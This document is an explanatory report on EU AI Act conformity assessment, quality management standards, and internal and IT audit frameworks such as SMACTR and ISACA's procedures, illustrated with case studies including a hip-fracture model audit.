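The European Commission's *Article 17* lists thirteen aspects that a provider must cover in written policies, procedures and instructions. The provider needs a strategy for complying with the Act, including a procedure for managing modifications (point a). It needs methods for design (b), for development and quality control (c), and for testing before, during and after development (d). It must state which technical standards it applies and how it will meet any requirements they do not cover (e), and it must have procedures for handling data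 (f). It also needs a risk management system (g), post-market monitoring (h) and a procedure for reporting serious incidents (i). The remaining points cover communication with authorities and customers (j), record-keeping (k), resources, including security of supply (l), and the responsibilities of managers and staff (m).

Point (d) requires the provider to decide how often it will test. If the association's procedure requires quarterly tests of the flat-ranking model and the latest report is seven months old, an auditor can record a nonconformity without knowing how the model performs. But the Act does not require quarterly tests. If the procedure required tests only every three years, the auditor would have to argue that this was too infrequent to ensure compliance with the rest of the Act, and that finding would be much harder to defend.

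Providers can scale the quality management system to their size. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act in July 2026 to let small and medium-sized enterprises meet parts of Article 17 in a simplified way, provided they have no partner or linked companies. Previously, only microenterprises could do so. Manufacturers that already have a quality management system under product law can add Article 17's thirteen aspects to it. Financial institutions can rely largely on their existing governance rules, but they still need the Act's risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting.

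### Technical documentation and post-market monitoring

The technical documentation must show that the system meets its requirements, in a form that authorities and outside assessors can follow. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) summarises the nine sections that Annex IV of the Act requires. The provider describes the system, its intended purpose, its components and its development. The provider also explains how people monitor and control the system, and why it chose particular performance metrics. The documentation also includes the risk management system, changes made over the life cycle, the standards applied, the declaration of conformity and the post-market monitoring plan.

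Post-market monitoring means collecting and analysing data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, to check that it still complies. Some of the data will come from deployers. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so an assessor can criticise it before launch, for example if the association has no way of learning about applicants whom the model wrongly ranked low.

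The Commission was supposed to issue a binding template for these plans by February 2026. The Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers will have more freedom to fit the plans to their organisations, but auditors may find the plans harder to compare.

### Which systems take which route

The European Commission's *Article 43* and the Omnibus amendments assign each kind of system to a conformity assessment route. Some routes involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out these assessments.

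| High-risk system | Procedure | Assessor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | The provider or a notified body |
| Biometrics in other cases | Annex VII | A notified body |
| The other seven areas in Annex III | Annex VI | The provider |
| Products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added | Depends on the product's law |
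| Products under Section B of Annex I, such as aircraft, cars and now machinery | The product's own law, which will take in similar AI requirements | Depends on the product's law |

Under Annex VII, a notified body carries out the assessment that the provider does itself under Annex VI. The European Commission's *Annex VII* requires the notified body to examine the quality management system and the technical documentation, and then to keep the quality management system under surveillance. The provider can choose any notified body unless the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities or for EU institutions, in which case a market surveillance authority takes the role. Emotion recognition systems, the subject of the trial in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, belong to the biometric group, so their providers can assess themselves only if they have standards or common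 specifications to apply.

For the other seven areas, providers assess themselves whether or not a standard exists. If no standard exists, the maker of a tool for screening job applicants could therefore declare conformity using its own methods, while the maker of a face recognition system would need a notified body. The Commission can extend Annex VII to these areas after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

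For the product route, the original Article 43 added the AI requirements to a product's usual assessment but did not mention the quality management system. The Omnibus also requires an assessment of that system, so the manufacturer of an AI-based medical device undergoes both parts of the examination. Including AI does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to hire a notified body. If the product's law allows self-assessment under harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still self-assess, provided it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

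Notified bodies need expertise in the technology as well as the product. The Omnibus introduced codes that define what each body may assess. A body that examines remote biometric identification from video would presumably need the codes for remote identification and for systems that process images and video. AI agents fall under a code for emerging technologies.

### Application dates after the Digital Omnibus

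As of December 2026, the obligations for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance on post-market monitoring plans is due |
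| 2 December 2027 | Obligations begin for Annex III systems |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under product law to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Obligations begin for AI in Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

These dates are fixed, so even if the standards are late again, providers will have to comply from December 2027 and work out for themselves how to demonstrate compliance.

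### prEN 18286 and the other harmonised standards

Articles 8 to 17 mostly state required results and processes, with few technical details, which harmonised standards are supposed to supply. At the Commission's request, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write a standard, consultants check how its clauses match the law, and national standards bodies vote on it. The standard gains its legal effect when the EU cites it in the Official Journal. According to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026), a provider that follows a cited standard can claim a presumption of conformity. The provider must still obey the law, but it no longer has to justify its own method in detail.

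The draft standard for Article 17 is prEN 18286 ("prEN" marks a European standard that is not yet final). CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* reports that it was issued on 30 October 2025 and turns Article 17 into controls that organisations can implement and audit. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) still described the AI Act standards as awaiting publication in July 2026. Related drafts include prEN 18228 on risk management and prEN 18285. VDE, the German electrotechnical association, expects prEN 18285 to specify the phases of a conformity assessment and the evidence for each requirement.

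ISO/IEC 42001 and CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18286 both describe management systems, but for different purposes. An organisation that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 decides which of its AI activities to include and sets its own objectives for them. prEN 18286 defines quality as compliance with all the AI Act requirements that apply to providers, and ties the management system to the particular AI systems that the provider intends to put on the market or into service. It is narrower, because it does not cover companies that only use AI, and less flexible. A provider can leave out an ISO/IEC 42001 control if it justifies the omission, but it must address all thirteen aspects of Article 17 and can only adapt how it does so to its size.

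The association could reuse much of its ISO/IEC 42001 system, such as its document control and internal audits. It would have to add what the Act specifically requires, including incident reporting to authorities, and show that the whole system works for the flat-ranking model. A citation of prEN 18286 would still not create a presumption that the model is accurate or that its data are suitable, because those requirements need other standards.

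Bisconti and Galisai explain that such standards are difficult to write because models' outputs involve randomness and providers often lack control over all their data. A standard can still define reproducibility as stable measurements under controlled variation and call for laboratories to report confidence intervals. But a general standard, like ISO/IEC 42001, cannot set one error limit for every use, so Bisconti and Galisai would leave the limits to additional standards for each sector. Until those exist, a provider that follows a general standard closely may still have to justify its own limit.

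### capAI, an early procedure

Providers have not had to wait for CEN and CENELEC to get practical help. Spain's AI supervisory agency offers non-binding advice on Article 17 in AESIA's *Quality management system guideline*. An earlier and more complete procedure is capAI, which Luciano Floridi, Matthias Holweg and colleagues at the University of Oxford published in March 2022, when the Act was only a proposal. It takes the provider through five stages of a system's life:

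1. Design. The organisation states its values, defines what the system is for and assigns responsibility for it.
2. Development. It documents and checks the data and the model.
3. Evaluation. It tests the system and decides whether to deploy it.
4. Operation. It monitors the system, handles complaints and maintains it.
5. Retirement. It plans how to withdraw the system and manages the risks of doing so.

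The procedure has three outputs. The internal review protocol records the checks at each stage and how the organisation would prevent, respond to and correct failures. It is confidential, though the organisation could disclose it in a contract negotiation or a court case. The summary datasheet contains the information for the EU's public database of high-risk systems. An optional external scorecard describes the system's purpose, values, data and governance for customers and other interested people.

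For the flat-ranking model, the internal protocol might contain error rates for each group of applicants and a discussion of exploitable weaknesses. From the scorecard, applicants would learn what the model is for and who is responsible for it. This division is useful because a provider may write more candidly about faults in a confidential document, but it also means outsiders see only the provider's summary of its own assessment.

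capAI is based on the Commission's 2021 proposal, and the final Act has made much of it out of date. A provider now has to check the protocol against the final Articles 8 to 17 and Annex IV, and the datasheet against the current registration rules. capAI also has no legal status. A provider that used it would still have to prove that its method was adequate, whereas one that followed prEN 18286 after the standard was cited in the Official Journal could claim the presumption of conformity for the requirements it covers. capAI's five stages are still a sensible order of work, and they include retirement, which none of the thirteen aspects in Article 17 mentions.

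### From legal requirements to verification methods

A provider may know the order of work but not what evidence satisfies a particular article. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by breaking the Act into 11 requirements, 48 sub-requirements and 66 verification methods. The 11 requirements are the expert group's seven principles for trustworthy AI plus quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping.

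Each method has two labels. The first marks it as either a control, such as a governance structure or document, or a test of the system's behaviour or properties. The second marks whether it applies to data, models, processes or the final product. An assessor can therefore trace a piece of evidence back to the law. For example, an internal audit report belongs to the method "internal auditing", which is a control on processes. This method comes from ISO 9001 and supports the quality management requirement in Article 17.

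Buscemi and colleagues applied the scheme, including its quality management part, to a system that the Swedish vehicle maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on vehicles' internal networks.

| Sub-requirement | What the assessor checks | In the Scania case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality policy and objectives | Top managers have issued a policy with quality objectives and a commitment to comply | The policy sets objectives for detection accuracy, explainability and robustness, and engineers receive training |
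| Documented procedures | Every life-cycle stage has controlled, versioned documents | The team restricts access to model designs, rule sets, datasets and validation reports, and can trace changes |
| Internal quality audits | Periodic audits check processes and record corrective actions | Auditors review model histories, robustness tests, fairness checks and documents |
| Continuous improvement | Audit results, performance data and feedback lead to changes | The team updates models, rules, thresholds and documents |

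All four methods control processes, so the tests under robustness and technical documentation are needed to measure how many attacks the system misses. The four rows also do not cover all of Article 17. Other parts of the scheme deal with data, risk and incident reporting, but these rows leave out resources and security of supply.

Of the scheme's 66 methods, 53 are controls and only 13 are tests. Many controls are checks that something exists, such as a log or a policy, and the scheme sets no thresholds for what counts as good enough. It is therefore most useful as a checklist and a way to organise evidence. The Scania case shows that people can fill it in for a real system, although some entries are still instructions for future work. Buscemi and colleagues do not report whether two assessors would reach the same verdict.

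### When a changed system needs a new assessment

A conformity assessment covers the system as it was when assessed, plus any changes the provider planned for. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Such a change requires a new conformity assessment, even if the system stays with its current deployer. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications.

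The association could state in its documentation that it will retrain the flat-ranking model every quarter, on new applications but with the same inputs, and release each version only if its error rates stay within set limits. Those updates should not require a new assessment. Adding applicants' credit records as an input probably would require one, because it raises new questions about data and fairness. Using the scores to predict rent arrears would change the model's purpose.

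Under internal control, the provider decides whether a modification is substantial and must itself carry out a new conformity assessment if it is. Under Annex VII, the provider must tell the notified body about changes that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether they require a new assessment.

Ferrario gives a harder example, in which a hospital uses an AI system to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease among older people, the provider retrains the model every night for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's own engineers make further changes without the provider's direct oversight. Accuracy remains stable and the provider insists that it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree. If the hospital's changes amounted to a substantial modification,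 the hospital could become the provider. In such cases, the European Union now requires the original provider to hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing.

To settle such disputes, Ferrario proposes identifying a system by its intended function, its trustworthiness profile and its trustworthiness level. The profile is the set of commitments that define good performance, such as accuracy, safety and fairness, with a metric for each. The level combines the measurements into one of a few grades. In his illustration, accuracy and safety together determine whether a system's trustworthiness is high, medium or low. Fluctuations within a grade have no consequences, but when the system moves to another grade, the provider should consider a new conformity assessment. A change to the profile, like the hospital's new fairness constraints, also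 makes the system a different one unless the provider planned for the change.

The proposal responds to the Act's reliance on providers to foresee changes. Ferrario calls the idea that a provider could anticipate and analyse all permissible changes "practically untenable", especially for generative AI, whose purposes are vague and whose changes are hard to predict. A boundary on performance does not require the provider to predict what will cause a problem. It would also catch drift, which is not a substantial modification under the Act because the system itself has not changed. The provider therefore has to detect drift through monitoring and correct it.

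A combined grade can, however, obscure a weakness in one dimension when the others score well. Ferrario would tolerate a temporary decline in one dimension if the others remained high, but the Act requires a system to meet every requirement. A provider could set the grade boundaries so that falling below the legal minimum on any dimension always lowered the grade, but then the grade would add little to separate limits for each dimension. Providers would also choose the metrics and weights themselves. Ferrario wants them to declare and justify these choices in a standard format, which would at least let an auditor challenge them. He presents the proposal as conceptual and has not tested it as a compliance procedure.

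Bisconti and Galisai suggest a simpler arrangement, in which the provider writes a decision rule in advance, setting out what it can monitor continuously, what needs periodic testing and which changes call for a formal reassessment. The association might require a reassessment for any new input and for any gap of more than three percentage points between the error rates of two groups. This seems the more practical option for now, and it fits the procedure for managing modifications that Article 17 already requires. It is still uncertain how specific the rule must be for the changes it permits to count as "pre-determined" under the Act.

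Ferrario also notes that the Act has no test for deciding whether two stand-alone systems on the market at the same time are the same system. The Omnibus has made this more important. A high-risk system already on the market when the obligations begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities. The exemption extends to later units of the same "type and model". A provider could therefore launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and sell it for years without a conformity assessment, as long as it avoided significant design changes, including some that might have made the tool safer.

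## Auditing one product in five stages before launch

Under the AI Act's internal control procedure, a provider checks its own high-risk product before launch, mostly by reviewing documents. A company that wants to examine a product more closely, whether or not it is legally high-risk, can use SMACTR, an internal audit framework named after its five stages: Scoping, Mapping, Artifact Collection, Testing and Reflection. Raji, Smart and colleagues proposed it in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) while working at Google and at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation of which Google is a partner.

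A SMACTR audit is a first-party audit, since the auditors are employees of the company that makes the product. They assess the product against the ethical principles the company has adopted. They work alongside the engineers during development, and their report helps managers decide whether to launch.

### Why insiders should audit before launch

Outsiders usually audit a product that people are already using, and by then it may have harmed some of them. ProPublica's journalists, for example, could not have studied COMPAS scores before the courts adopted the tool. Raji and colleagues argue that internal auditors can start much earlier, while the company can still change the design or abandon the product.

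Employees also have better access. An outsider may only be able to send inputs to a model and read its outputs, while an employee can interview the engineers and inspect the training data and intermediate versions of the model.

Seeing inside the model may matter less than this suggests. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapted SMACTR for hospitals and gave access to the full training data a low priority, because a model can make almost no errors on its training data and still fail in use. It argued that auditors can get most of the benefit of access to the code by trying the model on new cases. Access to people is harder to replace. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examined the social network from outside, using the part of its code that was available. The auditors ended up with a list of points they could not investigate further, where SMACTR's auditors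 would have questioned engineers and collected documents.

Ordinary quality assurance can establish that a product works reliably, but a SMACTR audit is still needed because a reliable product can do harm, as a reliable power station does when it pollutes a river. SMACTR's auditors check whether the product fits the company's declared principles. Such principles are often vague, and a company that writes undemanding ones will face an easy audit. In 2020, Raji and colleagues defended using company principles as a guide because more formal standards were lacking. A company could now add the requirements of the AI Act to its audit criteria.

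Raji and colleagues admit that auditing is "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", which is the opposite of how companies usually develop AI. They think companies should slow down when a product could do serious harm.

### Methods from aerospace, medical devices and finance

SMACTR takes three methods from aerospace, where commercial airlines have about one accident in every two million flights. The simplest is the checklist. Raji and colleagues advise against yes/no questions, because people can answer a question like "Did you consider fairness?" without thinking. Asking "How did you choose the groups for your tests?" instead requires them to explain what they did.

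The second method is traceability, which means linking each requirement to its source and to the part of the design that meets it. This is difficult in machine learning because nobody can point to the weights that meet a given requirement, and engineers may have lost track of where a large dataset came from.

The third is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). Engineers list the ways a product could fail, with the causes and consequences of each, and then rank the failures so they can prevent the most important ones first. They draw on published reports of problems with similar products and on the experience of the people who design and manage this one. Raji and colleagues knew of no earlier use of FMEA to examine the ethical risks of AI products in large-scale use.

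SMACTR borrows from medical devices the idea that risk depends on intended use. An image-recognition algorithm that is harmless when used to find cats is dangerous when used to find tumours. US law requires device makers to keep a design history file with evidence of how they designed, tested and changed the product. SMACTR's equivalent is the algorithmic design history file (ADHF).

SMACTR's auditors need access similar to that of internal financial auditors, who can now normally see any record and question anyone they need to. When companies began to automate their accounts in the 1950s, financial auditors kept checking by hand, "around the computer". After the Equity Funding scandal and new anti-corruption law in the 1970s, companies built more controls into their accounting systems, and auditors had to examine the systems themselves.

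These industries plan and document their work more thoroughly than most AI developers do. An aircraft engineer usually has a written requirement to test against, but an AI auditor may first have to ask the team what the requirement was.

### The five stages and the two cases

The table shows what each team contributes and what the auditors carry forward.

| Stage | Purpose | From the product and engineering teams | From the auditors | Carried into the next stage |
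| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scoping | Establish what the product is for and whom it could harm | Product requirements document; statement of principles | Ethical review; social impact assessment | Intended uses and possible harms |
| Mapping | Find out how the product works and who made which decisions | Interviews; existing records | Stakeholder map; interview transcripts; first FMEA, using what the engineers know | A ranked list of possible failures |
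| Artifact Collection | Gather the documents and find the gaps | Model cards; datasheets | Audit checklist | Evidence about the data and model |
| Testing | See how the product behaves | Access to the product | Results of adversarial tests; risk chart | Failures with ratings |
| Reflection | Decide what has to change | A remediation plan, written jointly with the auditors | Summary report, based on the ADHF | Material for the launch decision |

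Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with an invented consultancy that has adopted five principles: transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. One client runs photo booths and wants a smile detector that triggers the camera. Another wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse, like those that real child protection agencies have used.

### Scoping

The auditors first read the product requirements document and confirm which principles apply. They also look for similar products, in their own company and elsewhere, to learn what went wrong with those. They do little with the product itself at this stage.

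They then write a social impact assessment, which describes how the product could affect people's health, rights, property and communities, and how the setting could make any harm worse. The assessment informs an ethical review by an internal board. Because developers may not notice their own assumptions, Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part. They also suggest asking reviewers, after their first judgement, whether they might later have reason to regret it.

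The smile detector looks harmless at this point. The worst outcome seems to be that the booth annoys or excludes some customers. The screening tool could contribute to a child's death or break up a family without good reason. It also leaves many more design choices open, including how far social workers should rely on its scores.

### Mapping

In the second stage, the auditors find out how the product was built. They record who worked on it, draw diagrams of the system and its development, and review documents from earlier versions. They also interview engineers and managers, using methods from ethnography, the close study of how a group of people works.

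The interviews can expose problems that no single team would notice. Suppose one team chose a dataset of celebrities because it was large, and another set a strict definition of a smile to avoid bad photographs. Each decision was reasonable, but together they might exclude customers who smile only slightly. The auditors should also ask what the team's metrics leave out. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish missed smiles from photographs of straight faces, and the choice between those errors depends on the company's values.

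The auditors begin the FMEA in this stage. For the photo booth, they realise that the camera may not respond to some autistic people, to people from cultures where it is customary to look serious in a formal portrait, and to anyone who does not want to smile. The design excludes these customers even if the model recognises every smile correctly, so an accuracy test would not reveal the problem.

False alarms from the screening tool could overwhelm staff and lead to the separation of families that might have recovered, while missed cases could leave children in danger. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, and the auditors have to find out who decided how to balance the two.

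### Artifact collection

Next, the auditors use a checklist to see whether they have all the documents they need. Model cards and datasheets are especially useful. A model card describes a model's intended uses, how its developers built and evaluated it, and how well it works for different groups of people. A datasheet describes a dataset, including who collected it, how, and whether anyone reviewed the ethics. Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, who co-authored SMACTR, had led the work on these formats.

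If documents are missing, the auditors can either tell the engineers to write them or do it themselves. This may be the only practical option in a fast-moving company, but a record written months later for an audit is weaker evidence than one made at the time of the decision. Auditors who write the documents also end up assessing their own work.

In the photo-booth case, the model card warns that people might misuse the detector by treating a smile as proof of happiness. The datasheet covers CelebA, a set of 202,599 face images with labels for 40 attributes such as glasses and smiling. The datasheet's demographic figures come from *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019).

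| Characteristic | Share of CelebA images |
| --- | --- |
| Female / male | 58.1% / 42.0% |
| Aged 45 or under / over 45 | 77.8% / 22.1% |
| Lighter skin / darker skin | 85.8% / 14.2% |

The sexes are fairly balanced in the dataset, but older people and people with darker skin are scarce. If age and skin tone were unrelated, a random sample of 1,000 images would include only about 31 of older people with darker skin. The auditors would have to find more photographs of this group to test the detector on it properly.

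Raji and colleagues printed the two skin-tone figures the wrong way round. An auditor who trusted their version would conclude that CelebA lacked people with lighter skin and might ask the engineers to add more, which would worsen the imbalance. A checklist would not catch this mistake, because every field in the datasheet has an entry. To find it, the auditor would have to trace the figures back to Merler and colleagues.

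### Testing and the risk rating

The auditors now review the documents and test the product, starting with the failures that the FMEA ranks highest. They mainly use adversarial testing, choosing inputs that they expect to cause failures. They might photograph the same person with a broad smile and a slight one. They might also test combinations of characteristics such as age and skin tone, since a model can work for each group separately and fail for people who belong to both. For the screening tool, they invent family profiles and vary details associated with race or income to see whether the scores change.

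In the fictional audit, the smile detector works less well for groups with few images in the data, which threatens the principle of fairness. Privacy is at risk in both projects because one handles images of faces and the other handles records about children.

The auditors then rate each risk by combining its likelihood with its severity. They estimate likelihood from how often the failure occurred in the tests, and severity from the social impact assessment and the interviews. Raji and colleagues use the ratings high, mid and low but do not prescribe a formula. One simple rule scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two scores. A result of 6 or 9 is high, 3 or 4 is mid, and 1 or 2 is low. The scores below are invented to show how the rule works.

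| Failure in the photo booth | Likelihood | Severity | Product | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The camera ignores customers who smile slightly | 3 | 2 | 6 | High |
| The booth keeps images of faces without consent | 1 | 3 | 3 | Mid |
| The camera takes a picture when nobody is smiling | 2 | 1 | 2 | Low |

The rule can underrate harms that are rare but extreme. If the screening tool missed a child in serious danger on rare occasions, the failure would score 1 for likelihood and 3 for severity, the same as the photo booth's privacy problem. Liu and colleagues recommend listing in advance any outcomes that should never happen, as surgeons do with operations on the wrong limb. An auditor could treat those outcomes as high risks whatever their scores.

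Many FMEAs also consider how easily people would notice a failure. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* multiplies scores for occurrence, severity and detection to get a risk priority number. A high detection score means that the failure would probably escape notice. In the paper's example, a hardware fault scores 1 × 5 × 1 = 5, and a faulty prediction from a model that is not robust scores 3 × 8 × 10 = 240. Liu and colleagues stress that the number only ranks risks and does not measure safety, so auditors should not declare every risk below a cutoff such as 50 acceptable. Different people may also score the same failure differently, and no FMEA is sure to include every failure.

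### Reflection and the decision to launch

In the last stage the auditors compare the test results with the principles from the first stage and update the FMEA. They and the engineers then write a remediation plan to reduce the most important risks. The ADHF brings together the documents from all five stages so that someone can later reconstruct the main decisions. The auditors summarize it in a report for managers, who decide whether to go ahead.

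For the smile detector, the engineers could retrain the model with more images of the groups that CelebA underrepresents. The consultancy could also switch the booth's smile trigger off by default, ask customers on the screen whether they want to use it, and explain how their images are stored. It would describe a smile as a popular photo pose and make no claims about the customer's feelings. With these changes, managers could approve the product.

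Leaving the trigger off by default would help people whom retraining might not. A customer who wants a serious portrait can use the ordinary button, so the model no longer has to work for everyone. The auditors could find this solution because they had examined the whole booth, including the screen, and customers' reasons for using it.

The child-abuse case may end with the project delayed or cancelled. More data might make the tool more accurate, but the consultancy would still have to decide whether to build the tool at all and whether its staff could complete the remediation plan. Under SMACTR, cancelling a project can be a successful audit result.

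### Open questions in the design

Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit. The auditors might soften a finding, perhaps without realising it, to protect a launch date or the company's reputation. SMACTR's auditors also help to write the joint remediation plan, whereas certification auditors must not suggest solutions. Their involvement makes the plan more practical but the follow-up less independent. The auditors also have no veto. Raji and colleagues see internal audits as one part of a larger system of checks, and the audit documents could later help outside auditors if the company released them.

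Raji and colleagues also do not say how a company should choose which products to audit. Few companies could carry out the full procedure for every product, and the framework allows a lighter version. But a company that audited only obviously dangerous products would probably have skipped the photo booth, whose problems became clear only during the audit. Companies could reduce this risk by doing a short scoping exercise for every product and a full audit of those that raised concerns. Scoping could still miss some problems, since the booth's exclusion of autistic customers came to light only in the second stage.

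SMACTR's most serious gap is that it sets no threshold for acceptable performance. Suppose the smile detector missed 4 per cent of smiles from people with lighter skin and 7 per cent from people with darker skin. The auditors would know that the model worked less well for people with darker skin, but they would have no rule for deciding whether the difference should stop the launch. Raji and colleagues recognise that engineers will ask this question, and they hope that ethical standards will come to include thresholds, as safety engineering does. Until then, the decision depends on the judgement of people who may want the product to launch.

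Liu and colleagues offer a partial solution for products already in use. Hospitals and developers can agree on a hard-stop threshold, a minimum performance level below which the hospital immediately withdraws the system. Before launch, a company could similarly fix its limits during scoping, when nobody yet knows how well the model will do. The limits would still be a matter of judgement, but managers would find it harder to adjust them to suit the results.

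A single audit before launch also provides little information about later versions. Raji and colleagues recommend continued adversarial testing after launch but set no timetable for it. SCARPI, a later framework whose designers criticise SMACTR, makes repeating the audit part of its procedure.

### Use since 2020

*Auditing Algorithms* (2020), a student thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands, was an early trial of SMACTR. It applied the framework to a version of the Dutch language model RobBERT that classifies the sentiment of a text, and concluded that such audits could help developers detect harmful behaviour early.

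A much more detailed example comes from medicine. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) used a modified form of SMACTR on a model they had developed to find hip fractures in X-rays. They had trained it on 45,786 images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, then tested it on 400 other X-rays from the same hospital, 200 of which showed fractures. The model found 191 of the fractures and raised one false alarm, and overall it did better than the five radiologists who read the same images.

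A radiologist examined the model's ten errors and noticed that several involved unusual bones. The team then searched the 400 X-rays and found six with Paget's disease, which distorts bone, or severe deformities of the hip. The model had got three of the six wrong, an error rate of 50 per cent against 2.5 per cent overall. With only six cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 12 to 88 per cent. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that such findings are not statistically reliable and treat them as leads for further tests. The team's planned comparisons by age, sex and type of fracture had shown nothing obviously wrong, so this problem would have been easy to miss.

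A test separate from the audit used 81 X-rays from Stanford University Medical Center in California. The model found only 30 of 40 fractures, and its sensitivity, the share of fractures it detects, fell from 95.5 to 75.0 per cent. It still ranked X-rays well from least to most suspicious, but the cut-off score that had worked in Adelaide was too high for Stanford. Lowering it from 0.62 to 0.0001 raised sensitivity to 97.4 per cent but caused more false alarms. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues concluded that the original setting would have made the model unusable at Stanford. A company that followed SMACTR but tested only with its own data could still have launched the model.

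The hip-fracture audit is good evidence that developers can find and publish serious faults in their own model. It is weaker evidence about commercial audits, because the team was mainly academics preparing for a clinical trial, with no launch date to meet. The team also had no data on patients' race or ethnicity, so it could not check for the kind of disparity in SMACTR's smile-detector case.

Other hospital projects have extended the method to products already on the market. *The Medical Algorithmic Audit* (Kale, Liu and Denniston, 2022) sets out a plan to apply it to DERM, which helps sort patients with suspected skin cancer at University Hospitals Birmingham in the UK. The protocol included interviews with participants to learn whether the audit helped staff detect and report problems. Vadera, in *Sonam Vadera*, describes a project at the same hospital trust that applied the medical version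 to a commercial system for reporting chest X-rays without a radiologist.

These projects give the user of a system a larger role than SMACTR did. A hospital usually cannot retrain a supplier's model, but it can require a doctor to check the results, exclude certain patients or stop using the system. It also has to find people who understand both the medicine and the software. *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare*, a review of the field, found no harmonised guidance on which roles an audit team needs and no formal requirement for how often to repeat the audit.

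## Repeating the audit as a cycle within IT governance

An audit before launch covers one version of a product, and SMACTR sets no date for the next audit. Information-systems auditors, who check the software and databases behind payrolls and bank accounts, already return to the same systems regularly and see whether managers have corrected earlier faults. AI models often run inside these systems, so some auditors and researchers want to include the models in the existing audits.

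The main professional body for such auditors is ISACA, which has more than 195,000 members. Its standard audit has three phases: planning, fieldwork and documentation, and reporting and follow-up. In *Innovation in the IT Audit Process*, Cooke (2018) advises auditors to keep a register of findings, with an owner and a status for each, so that managers can see which corrections are late. If the same fault keeps appearing in different applications, he recommends examining the process those applications share. For example, if the housing association's three models all had undocumented updates, one audit of how the association approves updates would be more useful than three similar reports.

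ISACA added guidance on auditing AI to the fifth edition of its IT Audit Framework, published in February 2026. Practitioners and academics had already proposed several procedures of their own.

### The data-mining stages as an audit outline

An early proposal came from Clark (2018), in *The Machine Learning Audit*, who was a machine-learning auditor at the US bank Capital One. He suggested that auditors follow the six stages of CRISP-DM, the Cross Industry Standard Process for Data Mining, because most data scientists work in roughly that order even if they have never read it. At each stage the auditor has something to check:

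1. Business understanding. What is the model for, and which facts about a case should it use?
2. Data understanding. Where do the data come from, and could any variable introduce bias?
3. Data preparation. How did the data scientists clean and rescale the data?
4. Modelling. Did they keep the test data separate from the training data, and can this type of model give the explanations the business needs?
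5. Evaluation. Are the model's decisions acceptable as well as accurate?
6. Deployment. Have staff piled hand-written fixes on top of the model, so that nobody can tell any more which changes would improve it?

Clark's most practical suggestion, unlike some of these checks, requires no statistics or programming. For a model that approves loans, the auditor invents applicants from rich, average and poor neighbourhoods, with high, median and low incomes, and from each of three ethnic groups. The auditor runs every combination through the model more than once to check whether the answers are consistent, and compares applicants who differ in only one respect. Three values for each of three characteristics make 27 applicants. Clark puts the total at 84, apparently by counting the ways to choose any three of the nine values, which wrongly includes combinations such as three incomes with no neighbourhood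 or ethnic group. A real model would also need values for characteristics such as credit score and employment, so the number of combinations would grow quickly.

Clark's outline follows the data scientists' work and has no stage in which auditors report their findings or check the corrections. *A Proposed High-Level Approach to AI Audit* (Piazzi, 2024) adds planning and closing phases around audits of the data and the algorithm, but its procedure ends with recommendations, so it also has no stage for checking the corrections.

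### Pragmatic auditing

In *Pragmatic auditing*, Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024) kept ISACA's three phases and changed what auditors do in each. The team included researchers from Volkswagen and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. They designed the procedure so that internal and external auditors can use it at any point in a system's life. They want auditors to repeat it as developers release new versions.

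In the planning phase, the auditor reads any earlier reports and maps the system onto a life-cycle model with four parts: formalisation (deciding what the system is for, who will use it and how to measure success), data management, model management and deployment. Developers should specify each step before they build it, document it as they go and assess the result. Each step has an owner, and each critical phase ends with a justified decision to continue or stop. The auditor and the developers can therefore agree at an early stage which documents the auditor will need and who should have them.

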